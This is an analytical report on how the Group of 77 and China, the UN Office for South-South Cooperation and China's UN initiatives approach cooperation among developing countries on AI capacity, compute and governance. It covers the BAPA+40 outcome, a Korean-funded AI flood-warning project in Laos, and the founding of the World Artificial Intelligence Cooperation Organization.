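# The Group of 77 and China and South-South cooperation on AI

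## The Group of 77's case for South-South cooperation on AI

The Group of 77 and China (the Group, or G77) is the main negotiating bloc of developing countries at the United Nations. Seventy-seven countries founded it on 15 June 1964, at the end of the first UN Conference on Trade and Development in Geneva. It now has more than 130 members, about two-thirds of UN member states. They negotiate together on economic and development questions such as aid, debt, trade and climate finance, and in recent years they have also taken common positions on artificial intelligence.

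The Group of 77 and China complains that a few countries and companies hold most of the computing power, data and trained models used in AI. The result is an AI divide, a gap between countries in access to AI and in the ability to build, adapt and govern it. To close the gap, the Group asks developed countries for money and technology. It also proposes South-South cooperation, in which developing countries share knowledge, skills, technology or money with one another. How much this cooperation can achieve depends on what these countries have to share, and the Group's diplomats have made fairly modest claims about that.

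Joint texts go out in the name of "the Group of 77 and China" because China's status is ambiguous. The Group lists China as a member, while the Chinese government describes itself as a supporter that works with the Group. The distinction is a formality on most subjects but matters more on AI, because no other country in the bloc has an AI industry close to China's.

Each year one member chairs the Group and speaks on its behalf. Iraq held the chair in 2025 and Uruguay in 2026. The chair looks for wording that every member can accept, without a vote. In *37th Annual Meeting of Senior Officials of the Group of 77*, the Maldivian official Mariyam Midhfa Naeem (2026) thanked Iraq for its efforts to reach consensus on the draft of the 2025 ministerial declaration, then expressed a regret on behalf of her own delegation. This process favours sentences that members have accepted before, so whole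 paragraphs reappear from year to year, and the informative parts are usually the additions and omissions. The declarations are political statements and are not legally binding.

### South-South and triangular cooperation

North-South cooperation is the older and larger channel, through which developed countries provide aid, finance and technology to developing countries. In South-South cooperation, both partners are developing countries. Triangular cooperation is South-South cooperation supported by a developed country or an international organisation, for example if a European donor paid for Indian engineers to train civil servants in Malawi.

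The G77's *Third South Summit Outcome Document* (2024), which heads of state and government adopted in Kampala, lists the Group's fixed principles for South-South cooperation as respect for each country's sovereignty and independence, national ownership, equality between the partners, help without conditions, non-interference in internal politics, and mutual benefit. This means that the country receiving help decides what it needs, and the provider attaches no policy conditions of the kind that the International Monetary Fund sets for its loans. For triangular projects, the leaders added that developing countries must lead the work and that the outside party should act at their request.

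Mutual benefit is probably the most consequential of these principles for AI, because it allows for commerce. The G77's *Ministerial Declaration* (2025) explicitly recognises a contribution of South-South cooperation in trade and investment. On that reading, a company from one developing country that sells cloud services in another could be taking part in South-South cooperation just as much as a university that offers free courses, although the two have very different effects on who depends on whom.

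### From Havana to Geneva

The recent form of the argument starts with the G77's *Havana Declaration on “Current Development Challenges”* (2023), from that September's summit on science, technology and innovation. The declaration mentions AI in one clause, at the end of a paragraph about internet connectivity. The leaders wanted conditions that would ensure "ethical, reliable, and more equitable development, access and use of artificial intelligence". They addressed that paragraph to the international community and the UN, and made no requests of one another in it.

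The leaders gave their reasons for South-South cooperation separately, and these were about science in general. They argued that developing countries have complementary resources and expertise, and face common problems, so a solution that works in one country may be useful in another. The argument is sensible, but the commitments that followed from it were thin. The leaders only encouraged "discussions on the possibilities of establishing new platforms" for South-South exchange, and agreed that their science ministers should meet regularly, "as appropriate".

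The most concrete item was the Consortium on Science, Technology and Innovation for the South (COSTIS), a scientific body of the Group's own that had stopped working. In Havana the leaders reaffirmed an earlier decision to restart it and urged members to work out how to make it function. Four months later, in Kampala, they repeated both in nearly the same words. The ministers did not mention COSTIS in their 2025 paragraphs on science and on South-South cooperation. COSTIS looks best suited to run joint AI research, but the Group has not reported in any of these texts that anyone has revived it. Another Havana decision was carried out in January 2024, when the UN General Assembly proclaimed 16 September the International Day of Science, Technology and Innovation for the South.

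At the Kampala summit of January 2024, the G77 leaders repeated the Havana clause on AI word for word but said more about why South-South cooperation had become urgent. They pointed to a steady decline in development assistance from rich countries and concluded that they had to reinvigorate cooperation among themselves, drawing on the "capacities, knowledge, technologies and infrastructure existing in the South". They resolved to launch South-South initiatives in the areas covered by their outcome document and told their foreign ministers to follow up every year, but they named no AI project, lead country or budget. For institutional support they looked to the UN Office for South-South Cooperation, which promotes such work across the UN system, and to the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries.

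The leaders had not connected AI with South-South cooperation in Havana or Kampala. The ministers did so in New York in September 2025, when they called for joint research and venture programmes between developing countries "in areas like food security and nutrition, pandemic prevention and vaccines and artificial intelligence". They also wanted more resources for the scientific institutions of the South. They had also become more wary of AI, warning that it and other new technologies could widen inequality, reinforce "structural dependencies" and leave governments with less room to make their own policy.

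Most of the detail comes from statements that the chair delivered around the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new UN forum. Iraq's delegation delivered the G77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025) at the launch meeting on 25 September 2025. The statement lists what international cooperation must prioritise, with South-South and triangular cooperation last, after capacity-building (training people and strengthening institutions), finance, technology transfer and data. The G77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), from the first consultations on the Dialogue on 13 January 2026, requests finance, capacity-building and technology transfer "in particular from developed to developing countries" and does not mention cooperation within the South.

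Uruguay's delegation gave the fullest version of this case on 8 May 2026, at a preparatory session in New York. The statement it delivered, *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), devotes one sentence to South-South and triangular cooperation, covering joint research, shared expertise, capacity-building, and AI applications that suit local needs. That sentence follows the statement's central economic demand, that developing countries "must not remain mere consumers of AI technologies".

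The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) from CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy. Uruguay's delegation set out four priorities there: permanent capacity-building, ways to finance it, a Dialogue that leads to practical projects, and better coordination inside the UN. In the G77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) from Geneva, South-South cooperation is again one item in a list under the first priority, after technology transfer, technical assistance, and access to data and infrastructure. The Group's negotiators do not seem to treat cooperation among developing countries as their main instrument on AI, since across these statements they spend far more words on what they want from others.

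The foreign ministers met again on 25 September 2026 and reaffirmed, in the G77's *Ministerial Declaration* (2026), their commitment to implement the Kampala outcome in full. The 2024 position on South-South cooperation therefore remains in force.

### Skills, compute and knowledge

The demands fall roughly under three heads, and the balance between self-help and outside help differs a good deal from one to the next.

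Developing countries have most to offer each other in skills. The Group asks its members to share expertise, build one another's capacity and develop applications for local conditions. The South-South programmes that G77 ministers listed in 2025 included India's Technical and Economic Cooperation programme, the Singapore Cooperation Programme, Pakistan's technical assistance programme and a Chinese training seminar. The ministers did not describe any of these as AI training, but a government that already trains foreign officials can add AI courses. In Havana the leaders also agreed to invest more in scientific education at home and to find ways of countering the brain drain, the loss of trained specialists to richer countries.

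In 2025, the Group's ministers welcomed General Assembly resolution 78/311, on AI capacity-building, and encouraged developed countries in particular to increase investment and long-term financial support for this work. The UN's role is to connect the expertise of agencies such as UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union with the needs that countries identify. In Geneva, the G77 speaker also asked for capacity-building to go beyond "isolated training activities" and strengthen universities, research centres, regulators and public administrations. That is a fair criticism of much existing practice, and it applies to short courses from China or India as much as to those from the EU.

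Compute is the processing power, chiefly from specialised chips in data centres, needed to train and run AI models. The Group asks almost nothing specific of its own members on compute. The Kampala reference to infrastructure existing in the South is general, and the May 2026 statement does not include compute among its four components of South-South cooperation. A regional computing centre that several countries pay for and share would be an obvious proposal, but Uruguay's delegation did not make it in May or July.

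The group's list of requests to the rest of the world is much longer. In May the G77 speaker called for equitable, affordable and non-discriminatory access to computing resources and foundation models (large general-purpose models that other applications run on), and for more investment in the electricity, connectivity and data systems they depend on. The leaders in Havana had wanted an international technology framework to give developing countries preferential access to advanced technologies.

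The Group also objects to limits on the flow of technology, though its language has softened. In Havana, the G77 leaders said that nobody should restrict developing countries' access to information and communication equipment. They also rejected technological monopolies and told states that dominate the field not to use their lead to contain the development of others. In May 2026 the Group's speaker warned that measures restricting technology flows risk widening the AI divide, but asked only for careful examination of them. Export controls on advanced chips are the obvious target, though the speaker named no country or measure. The milder wording may simply reflect the setting, since the Havana text came from a summit of the Group and the May statement from a consultation open to the whole UN.

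The Group asks both its own members and developed countries to share knowledge. Its members are to do research together, exchange results and, at least on paper, revive COSTIS. The leaders in Havana also backed open science, which would give citizens free access to research results. The Group wants developed countries to transfer technology. The 2025 ministers asked for this on "concessional and preferential terms", and the May 2026 speaker asked for "fair and equitable" terms. The Group also wants global rules on data that would give developing countries a share of the benefits, monetary and otherwise. The ministers also called for digital public goods, in which they included freely usable AI models, to be protected from monopolies and unfair practices.

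Language is the best example of what South-South research could add. The May speaker said that developers train most AI systems on data from a limited number of languages and contexts, and called for multilingual systems and local data. Swahili, Hausa and Quechua each have speakers in several developing countries. Universities in those countries could build datasets together, and they have more reason and more material to do so than a laboratory in California.

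### A complement, not a substitute

The Group's central claim is that South-South cooperation complements North-South cooperation and does not replace it. The leaders wrote this into the Kampala document twice, and the ministers repeated it in 2025. Both texts place it close to the claim that developed countries "should bear the primary responsibility in financing for development". The two are connected because donors would have an excuse to give less if South-South cooperation could replace aid. The wording already protected this old financial claim before anyone applied it to AI.

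The Group of 77's account of what developing countries can do for each other in AI is accurate for skills and for much of knowledge. Expertise is easy to share, and people who teach it don't lose it. An agricultural model that works for smallholders in one country may need only modest changes to work in another, and adapting a freely downloadable model takes far less hardware than training one from scratch.

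Chips and money are different, because a country that gives them away no longer has them. Most of the Group's members are short of both. In 2025 the Group's ministers put developing countries' spending on foreign debt at $1.4 trillion a year, about seven times what they receive in aid. The Group has its own fund for joint projects, the Perez-Guerrero Trust Fund. The ministers said it had supported some 400 projects in its first forty years, or about ten a year across all subjects, and they appealed to members for more contributions. A fund on this scale can pay for workshops and joint studies but could hardly pay for data centres.

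The Group's demands imply that countries lacking chips and money mostly cannot supply them to one another. The Group wants developing countries to share what they know, and developed countries and international lenders to pay for the expensive parts and allow access to the technology. This is more realistic than Southern self-reliance, but it leaves the plan dependent on donors. The G77 ministers noted that developed countries had never met their target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in aid, more than fifty years after adopting it, and cited projections that aid would fall by between 9 and 17 per cent in 2025. In Kampala, the leaders had given falling aid as a reason to cooperate more with one another. They called this cooperation a complement to help from donors, but it is a substitute when countries turn to it because donors have left.

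The Group's specific requests on AI finance are also weaker than the principle of primary responsibility behind them, which implies that somebody owes the money. In Geneva the Group asked governments to implement "innovative voluntary financing options", the subject of a report by the UN Secretary-General. Nobody would be obliged to contribute under a voluntary scheme.

CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026) quotes a statement by two civil-society coalitions that a handful of US and Chinese corporations control over 90 per cent of the world's AI data-centre capacity. The figure comes from campaigners, but nobody seriously disputes that the two countries lead. In May 2026 the Group's speaker described the countries and corporations that control data and computing power as "mainly from the North". That is true, but it leaves out China, the one partner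 named in the bloc's title, which could supply computing power in quantity. For a small African or Pacific state, South-South cooperation on computing power would in practice often mean buying or borrowing from Chinese companies. The terms might well be better than those offered elsewhere, but despite the principle of equality the relationship would still be very unequal, because those companies would own the machines.

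The South Centre addressed this risk more directly than the Group did. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) warned that most developing countries risk entrenching their dependence on foreign AI, including systems that outsiders have trained on those countries' own national data. It proposed that governments treat training data as a sovereign resource, and it backed open-source AI as a way to avoid "lock-in to any single tech ecosystem". That advice applies equally to Chinese and American suppliers. But tight national control makes data harder to pool, and joint research on shared languages needs pooled data.

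The South Centre recommended seven actions and listed partnerships based on South-South cooperation third, after data governance and finance. On finance, it supported a proposed Global Fund on AI. It also called for moving from declarations of intent to "measurable, financed, and auditable outcomes", a stricter test than the Group has set. Uruguay's delegation told the Geneva meeting to judge the Dialogue by whether more developing countries gain access to knowledge, infrastructure, financing, technology and partnerships, but gave no starting figure, target or date.

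A framework for measuring South-South cooperation exists. In 2025 the ministers praised a new manual for testing the framework and asked UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD) to help countries apply it. Using the framework is voluntary, so a government can run an AI course for its neighbours, count it as South-South cooperation, and publish nothing about who attended or what they could do afterwards.

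## The BAPA+40 outcome and the UN Office for South-South Cooperation

In 1978, governments meeting in Buenos Aires adopted the Buenos Aires Plan of Action (BAPA) on technical cooperation among developing countries. They met there again in March 2019 for an anniversary conference, BAPA+40, and adopted a text that is still the UN's reference document on South-South cooperation. The UN Office for South-South Cooperation (UNOSSC) dates from 1974 and operates inside the UN Development Programme (UNDP). In Kampala, the Group of 77's leaders looked to this office for institutional support, so its record is a reasonable guide to what the UN can add on AI.

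### What governments agreed in Buenos Aires

The UN General Assembly's *Buenos Aires outcome document of the second High-level United Nations Conference* (2019) mentions AI once, near the end. In it, governments encouraged one another to "conduct relevant studies and convene dialogues", with UN support, on how developing countries could manage and benefit from AI, big data and robotics. This was a reasonable request in 2019, but no government committed to providing training or sharing computers.

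Several of the general provisions matter more for AI than that clause. On technology, governments encouraged access and transfer "on mutually agreed terms", which means the owner must consent and can set a price. In 2025 the Group's ministers went much further and asked for concessional and preferential terms. The 2019 text also covers joint work on research capacity and on managing information networks. Governments called on countries with world-class scientific institutions to consider offering more scholarships to students from the South. They also called on the UN to help match countries' technology needs with available solutions.

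Under the capacity-building provisions, UN agencies help developing countries, at their request, develop the people and institutions they need to run their own South-South programmes. Governments also wanted more cooperation in scientific, technical and vocational education.

The BAPA+40 outcome document is most practical on triangular cooperation. Developed countries and international organisations can share costs, run joint research projects, exchange staff, pay for training in a third country or support centres of excellence, while the country that asked for help retains ownership of the work. Most AI projects between poor countries would need such an arrangement to pay for the equipment. In the same passage, governments conceded that they needed "more evidence and rigorous information" on the scale and impact of triangular cooperation.

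Governments at BAPA+40 reaffirmed the UN Office for South-South Cooperation (UNOSSC) as the focal point for South-South and triangular cooperation in the UN system. Its tasks are to support policy dialogues, programmes and training, help governments find partners, and spread good practice. This makes the office a broker that cannot require governments to do anything.

### The argument over commitments

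Diplomats settled the text before the conference opened. IISD (2019), a sustainable-development think tank that covers UN negotiations, reported that the negotiators from Lithuania and Uganda circulated a final draft on 6 March under a silence procedure, in which a draft stands unless a government objects by a deadline. The deadline passed on 8 March. Representatives of 160 countries adopted the document two weeks later, and the UN General Assembly endorsed it without a vote on 15 April. When any government can block a text, negotiators tend to settle on wording that places no burden on any country.

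Some campaigners thought BAPA+40 had produced no commitments. IBON International, an organisation that works with grassroots groups on development, made this complaint in the title of *BAPA+40 ends with no commitments, without heeding civil society*. The complaint about commitments is largely right about the text. Governments set no sum of money, no deadline, and no number of projects or trainees. They acknowledged that a shortage of resources was holding South-South cooperation back, then asked UN agencies to do several new things "within existing resources", a phrase that appears twice in one sentence about UN support for technology transfer and other work. Governments did renew their existing commitment to the UN's development goals for 2030.

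Achim Steiner, then the head of UNDP and secretary-general of the conference, took a much more favourable view. According to UN News (2019), he told the closing ceremony that the conference had provided "a roadmap for South-South and triangular cooperation". The roadmap lacks dates, which such plans usually include.

Developing countries' delegates made the better case for a voluntary text, in speeches reported in UN Press' *World Leaders Adopt Outcome Document Urging Greater South-South Cooperation*. Zimbabwe's representative made the Group's usual point that South-South cooperation does not replace donors' responsibilities. Belize's delegate complained that aid was stagnating or falling even as cooperation among developing countries grew. Binding targets would have given donors' duties to countries that are still poor. Governments can also do a lot without an obligation. Chile's cooperation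 agency, for example, carried out more than 150 projects in 2018 and gave 762 grants for study and internships.

This is a good argument for voluntary help but a much weaker one for voluntary reporting, since a government that chooses to run a project can still report the results. Colombia's representative told the conference that results must be clear, concrete and tangible, and described a model her government had built to estimate the costs and benefits of its own cooperation. In the outcome document, governments only encouraged developing countries to set up such systems.

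### AI in UNOSSC's plans

AI came up again in May 2025, at the 22nd session of the High-level Committee on South-South Cooperation, the forum in which UN member states review this work. UNOSSC later reported that delegations named AI and digital transformation as priorities for future cooperation, and that participants in the thematic discussion stressed how much AI could do for development. Its account does not attribute any offer of money or training to a particular government. The Committee adopted two decisions, 22/1 and 22/2, and will next meet in 2027.

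A month later the office published *Forging Transformative Pathways in South-South and Triangular Cooperation* (Abdellatif, 2025), its third global report on the subject. The lead author, Adel Abdellatif, a development consultant with long UN experience, warned that continuing "business-as-usual" would put the relevance and credibility of South-South cooperation at risk. UNOSSC has since cited the report for its treatment of AI's potential in the Global South, though none of its four chapters is specifically about AI.

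Governments then left AI out of the UN General Assembly's main resolution on the subject, *South-South cooperation* (2025), which they adopted as resolution 80/156 on 15 December 2025. The closest they came was to encourage building "digital technologies, including emerging ones" into development strategies. They also called for more programmes to improve young people's digital skills and invited UNOSSC to support policies that narrow digital divides. Oddly, a 2019 text is more explicit about AI than this one, which came three years after the release of ChatGPT. Perhaps governments thought AI belonged in its own UN process, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was then in preparation.

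UNOSSC's *Integrated results and resources framework* for 2026–2029 lists "digital transformation and AI governance" in a footnote as one of four high-priority areas, alongside climate, debt and inclusive development. The indicator attached to that footnote counts how many strategies with action plans UNOSSC's partners agree across all four areas, so UNOSSC could do well on it without a single strategy on AI. No other indicator measures AI cooperation between countries. The remaining references to AI are about UNOSSC's own office work, such as using it to review planning documents and run a knowledge hub.

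The framework is a draft, which UNOSSC intends to update during its first year, and the columns for baselines, milestones and targets are still blank. One promising indicator counts the solutions that governments adopt, adapt, scale up or finance after UNOSSC has brokered them, which is closer to measuring results than a count of meetings. A breakdown by subject would show whether any of these solutions involved AI. However, the figures would be reported by partners, who have an interest in reporting success.

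Much of the plan depends on a new Global Alliance for South-South and Triangular Cooperation, a voluntary body that UNOSSC coordinates. According to Gulf Times' *UN to launch global alliance for South-South Co-operation to drive sustainable development* (2026), the UN chose 12 September 2026 for the launch, and the members include governments, UN agencies, development banks, universities and companies. The article mentions AI only in comments by Abdullah Bandar al-Otaibi of Qatar University, who expected applications in health and disaster management to be among the first to benefit. Al-Otaibi thought that continuous funding would be a challenge but that the main obstacle would be adapting a successful solution to another country's institutions, laws and local conditions.

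### The foresight proposal of April 2026

UNOSSC made its most direct attempt to connect its work with AI in *Anchoring South-South and triangular cooperation in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a concept note that it dated 20 April 2026. The office proposed a foresight exercise, a structured study of possible futures, for selected least developed, landlocked, small-island and middle-income countries. The exercise would cover the next 10 to 15 years and only civilian uses of AI.

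In the exercise, UNOSSC asked which futures for AI were most plausible in these countries, and what opportunities, risks and constraints each would bring. It also asked how far South-South and triangular cooperation could speed up the development, use and governance of AI there, and by what mechanisms. Finally, it asked which policies, partnerships and investment models governments could choose, and how they could put the cooperation into effect.

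UNOSSC mentioned shared computing power, which the Group's speakers left out of their statements, but only in brackets, as one example of a regional approach along with digital markets and "talent mobility schemes". Sharing could help a small country that could never keep a cluster of AI chips busy but might use a tenth of one. The countries involved would have to settle who hosts the machines, who supplies the electricity, whose jobs run first and which country's law protects the data. UNOSSC did not address these questions, and named no site, owner or price.

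Talent mobility would let AI specialists work more easily in other developing countries. UNOSSC listed brain drain among the constraints on these countries. A specialist who moves from Malawi to Kenya stays in the region, but Malawi still loses the specialist, so a mobility scheme would need some provision for return or remote work. Governments had set a modest precedent in the BAPA+40 outcome, where they welcomed the decision of some regions to drop visas for one another's citizens.

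UNOSSC proposed three outputs. A foresight paper would be ready by the end of June 2026, with a consultative draft for governments before the Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 July. A policy dialogue with interested governments, companies and researchers would take place by the same date. By the end of September the exercise would produce a "pipeline" of potential projects for partners to take up. UNOSSC offered to host the exercise, find experts and distribute the findings, but did not give a budget.

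None of the three seems to have become public by early December 2026, although UNOSSC may have circulated drafts among governments. The timetable was ambitious, allowing about ten weeks between the concept note and the paper, and UNOSSC worded nearly everything as something that "would" or "could" happen. In 2026 UNOSSC was still proposing a paper and a dialogue that governments had more or less asked for in 2019, in the one clause of the BAPA+40 outcome that mentions AI.

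### A flood warning system in Laos

The office has a more tangible result from a project in Nakio, a village in the flood-prone Xebangfai river basin of central Laos. On 27 November 2025, the project's partners handed over an AI-based system that forecasts floods and warns residents, the first of its kind in the village.

UNOSSC's *Lao PDR Boosts Flood Preparedness* (2025) describes the system's three main parts: solar-powered hydrological stations that collect readings, AI software that uses sensor data to predict floods, and automated siren towers and text messages that warn residents. The project also had a national component, in which Korean experts advised officials in Vientiane, the capital, on turning the country's water data centre into a hub that would combine weather, river and hydropower data and run its own AI forecasts.

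South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT provided $4 million over 2021–2025 for P-LINK, a programme covering Laos, Cambodia, Thailand and Viet Nam. Of the four pilots, the partners describe only the Lao one as using AI. Cambodia and Viet Nam got water treatment plants, and Thailand got a data-driven system for managing tap water. UNOSSC ran the programme with its regional partners, the secretariat of the Mekong River Commission and the Mekong Institute, and with a Korean government think tank, the Science and Technology Policy Institute. The think tank hired Korean companies through Korea's public procurement service, and two of them, Hermesys and JL Soft, worked on the Lao system.

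The Mekong Institute and the two companies trained villagers, youth volunteers, district officers and provincial technicians. The course included classroom lessons with simple materials in Lao, demonstrations at the stations, practice with the software and an evacuation drill. Trainees learned how the predictions and alarms work, what to do when a siren sounds, and how to report a fault. The training suits a village, where a forecast is useless if people don't know where to go, but it does not equip anyone in Laos to build or retrain the model.

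UNOSSC has published much less about results. The evidence so far shows that the equipment exists and that residents practised using it. UNOSSC's account of the handover omits the number of people trained, the hours of warning residents can expect, and how often the system raises false alarms. Trainees filled in evaluation forms, but UNOSSC did not report the answers. The handover came after the main rainy season, so the system's first full season was in 2026.

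According to UNOSSC's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) on the project, the steering committee had also replaced the planned mid-term evaluation with a self-assessment and peer review, arguing that this better suited the spirit of South-South cooperation. The change removed one chance of an outside view of the programme. The committee moved the $30,000 set aside for the evaluation to monitoring, spot checks and work on sustainability. It did improve the indicators by adding some for each country, with separate figures for women and men and for direct and indirect beneficiaries. But the achievements UNOSSC listed to the end of 2024 were mostly activities, such as 36 preparatory meetings and 59 press releases and media reports.

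Upkeep is a more immediate worry. In 2024 the steering committee told the partners to fit running costs to national budgets and avoid high-maintenance technology. When officials met in Vientiane to discuss the national plan two days before the handover, they still had to secure a dedicated government budget for operation and maintenance, according to UNOSSC's *UN Fund for South-South Cooperation Supports Lao PDR’s High-Level National Dialogue* (2025). The district chief promised that the community would look after the system, and the project team promised continued help with training, but neither promise covers the cost of replacement sensors. In Laos the partners seem to have handled local adaptation fairly well but left funding for upkeep unsettled, although Al-Otaibi may be right that adaptation is usually the harder problem.

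It is also debatable how much of this was South-South cooperation. A UNOSSC director called the project "South–South and triangular cooperation in action", and officials from the four Mekong countries learned together, including on a study visit to Korea. But the money, software and suppliers came from a rich country outside the Group. The South contributed regional coordination, training and local knowledge. The Group itself recommends roughly this division of labour, which is also common in ordinary aid projects.

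Asia Business Daily's *'K-Science and Technology' Applied to Mekong Water, Energy, and Food Issues* reported that the ministry declared P-LINK complete in March 2026 and planned another phase for 2026–2028. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, was open about Korea's own interest, saying that the ministry would expand such projects while supporting Korean companies' expansion abroad. This interest is not improper, since mutual benefit is a principle of South-South cooperation, but Laos may find it hard to change supplier later.

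### The two funds and the measuring framework

Two UN funds could in principle pay for AI cooperation without depending on one donor's priorities. UNOSSC uses the United Nations Fund for South-South Cooperation for a range of South-South projects, and in October 2024 it opened a separate window in the fund for triangular cooperation. The Perez-Guerrero Trust Fund supports the Group's joint projects. In resolution 80/156, governments invited all countries able to do so, and developed countries in particular, to contribute more to both funds. They did not say how much either fund held or needed.

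The UN Fund has some connection with AI through Laos. UNOSSC credits the Fund in a headline with supporting the Vientiane meeting, but reports in the article below it that the Korean ministry funded the project. Most likely, Korea's money passed through the Fund, which would make both statements true. If so, the Fund has carried money for AI work, but a donor had already assigned that money to a particular project. This doesn't show that another government with a good AI proposal could apply and get a grant.

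There is no comparable sign that the Perez-Guerrero fund has spent money on AI. The General Assembly praised the fund's "catalytic support" in December 2025 but named no AI project. The fund supports about ten projects a year across all subjects. These could have included an AI workshop or joint study, but AI is unlikely to be a large part of its work.

Better accounting would help settle such questions. The BAPA+40 outcome invited interested developing countries to discuss voluntary ways to measure their cooperation. UNCTAD now leads work on the framework that the Group's ministers welcomed in 2025. The framework relies on data that each country collects about itself, and some countries are testing it with help from UNCTAD, the UN's regional commissions and UNOSSC. In December 2025 governments asked UNCTAD to provide data-collection tools and reporting systems, set up a platform for sharing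 methods, and brief them periodically on how countries use the manual.

The framework may not yet cover projects like the one in Nakio, because governments acknowledged only the importance of "exploring possible options" for measuring triangular cooperation. Most equipment-heavy AI projects will need an outside funder, so the UN could end up with decent figures for training courses and very poor ones for these more expensive projects.

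### The review of BAPA+40

Governments now have a chance to revise the 2019 approach. UNDP's Administrator recommended a review of the outcome document. In resolution 80/156, the General Assembly asked its president to appoint two diplomats, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, to lead talks on how to conduct the review. The ambassadors of Bulgaria and Iraq took on this role, and the Assembly adopted a resolution on the procedure on 28 July 2026.

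The G77 speaker welcomed it that day as the basis for a comprehensive review led by member states. The Group wants governments to assess progress since 2019, identify gaps and new challenges, and strengthen the support that UNOSSC and other UN bodies provide. It also wants to keep South-South cooperation voluntary. The speaker mentioned the widening digital divide but not AI, and called for an "action-oriented" review without proposing a target or funding amount.

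The speaker gave no dates for the review either, but two related items are on the UN calendar. Governments asked the Secretary-General to give the General Assembly session that opened in September 2026 a comprehensive report on South-South cooperation, including how far countries and UN bodies have carried out the BAPA+40 outcome. The High-level Committee, where delegations called AI a priority in 2025, meets again in 2027.

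## China's AI capacity-building programmes and the organisation it founded

In July 2024, the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted resolution 78/311, a Chinese proposal on AI capacity-building. Twenty-eight countries, almost all of them developing, sponsored the draft. The list of co-sponsors grew to 143 countries, including the United States, according to China Daily's *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation*. China has since followed the resolution with a discussion group at the UN and an international organisation in Shanghai.

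### What governments agreed in resolution 78/311

In the first paragraph of its *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024), the UN General Assembly resolved to bridge the AI divide and to cooperate more on capacity-building, "including through North-South, South-South and triangular cooperation". The rest of the resolution does not mention South-South or triangular cooperation.

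The practical suggestions are in the fifth paragraph, where governments encouraged one another to offer training, technical assistance, policy exchanges and joint research, and to set up shared laboratories and AI capacity-building centres. They addressed this to developed countries in particular, but also to "those developing countries in a position to do so". The Group of 77 usually insists that developed countries carry the main responsibility, so China was volunteering for a role that the bloc rarely assigns to a member in its texts.

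The resolution is not binding and sets no funding amounts or targets. It repeats the wording from Buenos Aires in 2019 that technology transfer should take place "on mutually agreed terms", and it excludes military AI. It also calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI systems. This wording suits China, whose companies face American restrictions on advanced chips, but the United States evidently found it mild enough to co-sponsor the resolution.

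In *The United Nations Call to Enhance International Cooperation*, Carlos Correa (2024), the head of the South Centre, called this clause and the resolution's favourable mention of open models crucial, because open models can help developing countries deploy AI and learn how to build it. Correa also warned that overcoming the wide differences in resources between countries would take substantial investment. The resolution leaves that investment to voluntary decisions.

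### The Group of Friends

A "group of friends" at the UN is an informal circle of countries with a shared interest in a subject, and it cannot bind its members. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, proposed the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building in September 2024, at a meeting that China hosted with Zambia. In *Deputy Secretary-General's message to the High-Level Meeting on International Cooperation*, Mohammed promoted the UN's own plans for a global fund for AI and a network of AI centres to the same audience.

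China and Zambia chaired the first meeting of the Group of Friends on 3 December 2024. China Daily reported that representatives of more than 80 other countries attended, including Egypt, Brazil, Pakistan, the United States, Britain and France. The two chairs collect suggestions from other governments, hold open meetings at the UN and invite officials to workshops in China.

In May 2026, China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, reported that four open meetings and three workshops in China had brought together "nearly 200 representatives from member states" (Fu, 2026, *Remarks by China’s Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*). The UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs was due to co-host a further workshop, for Africa and the Asia-Pacific, in Zhejiang province at the end of that month.

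This count of participants is hard to reconcile with an earlier one. In May 2025, according to CGTN's *AI capacity-building event hosted by China and Zambia at UN* (2025), Fu said that two seminars in Beijing and Shanghai had already drawn over 180 participants from more than 40 countries. If both figures were counted the same way, fewer than 20 people would have attended the third workshop. Fu was probably counting different things. The 2025 figure covered all participants since the resolution was adopted, while the 2026 figure covered only representatives of member states since the Group of Friends was created. Either way, the programme reached perhaps a hundred people a year.

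It is also unclear what the participants learned. Fu described the seminars in 2025 as a chance to share best practices and discuss global AI governance. A year later the ambassador said that participants had witnessed "firsthand the dynamic momentum of AI development". These sound more like policy seminars and study visits than courses on training or adapting models. Such seminars can be useful to an official who has to write a national AI strategy. However, Fu gave no syllabus, entry requirements or test results, and nobody seems to have published a follow-up of the participants. A survey a year after the training could ask whether they still worked on AI and how they had used the training.

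### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its stated aim is to promote cooperation and governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

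*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a body of post-Soviet communications authorities, gives the clearest list of the organisation's tasks. The three main functions are harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work with one another, and supporting open-source AI. Training is not among them, though the organisation's broader objectives include wider access to AI technologies and services.

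Standards may be the most important of the three. A common standard lets a ministry connect software from several suppliers and replace one of them later. But companies that already build to a standard have an advantage when other countries adopt it. Chinese companies would probably be well placed to gain that advantage through WAICO, which China started, though much would depend on how it makes decisions.

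China has not publicly explained how the AI organisation it founded will be governed. Its announcements of the founding agreement's signing and ratification leave out the organisation's governing bodies, voting rules, budget and contributions, and the number of ratifications needed for the agreement to enter into force. Small members can outvote the host country if each member has one vote and the budget is shared, but they are unlikely to do so if the host pays for everything and appoints the staff.

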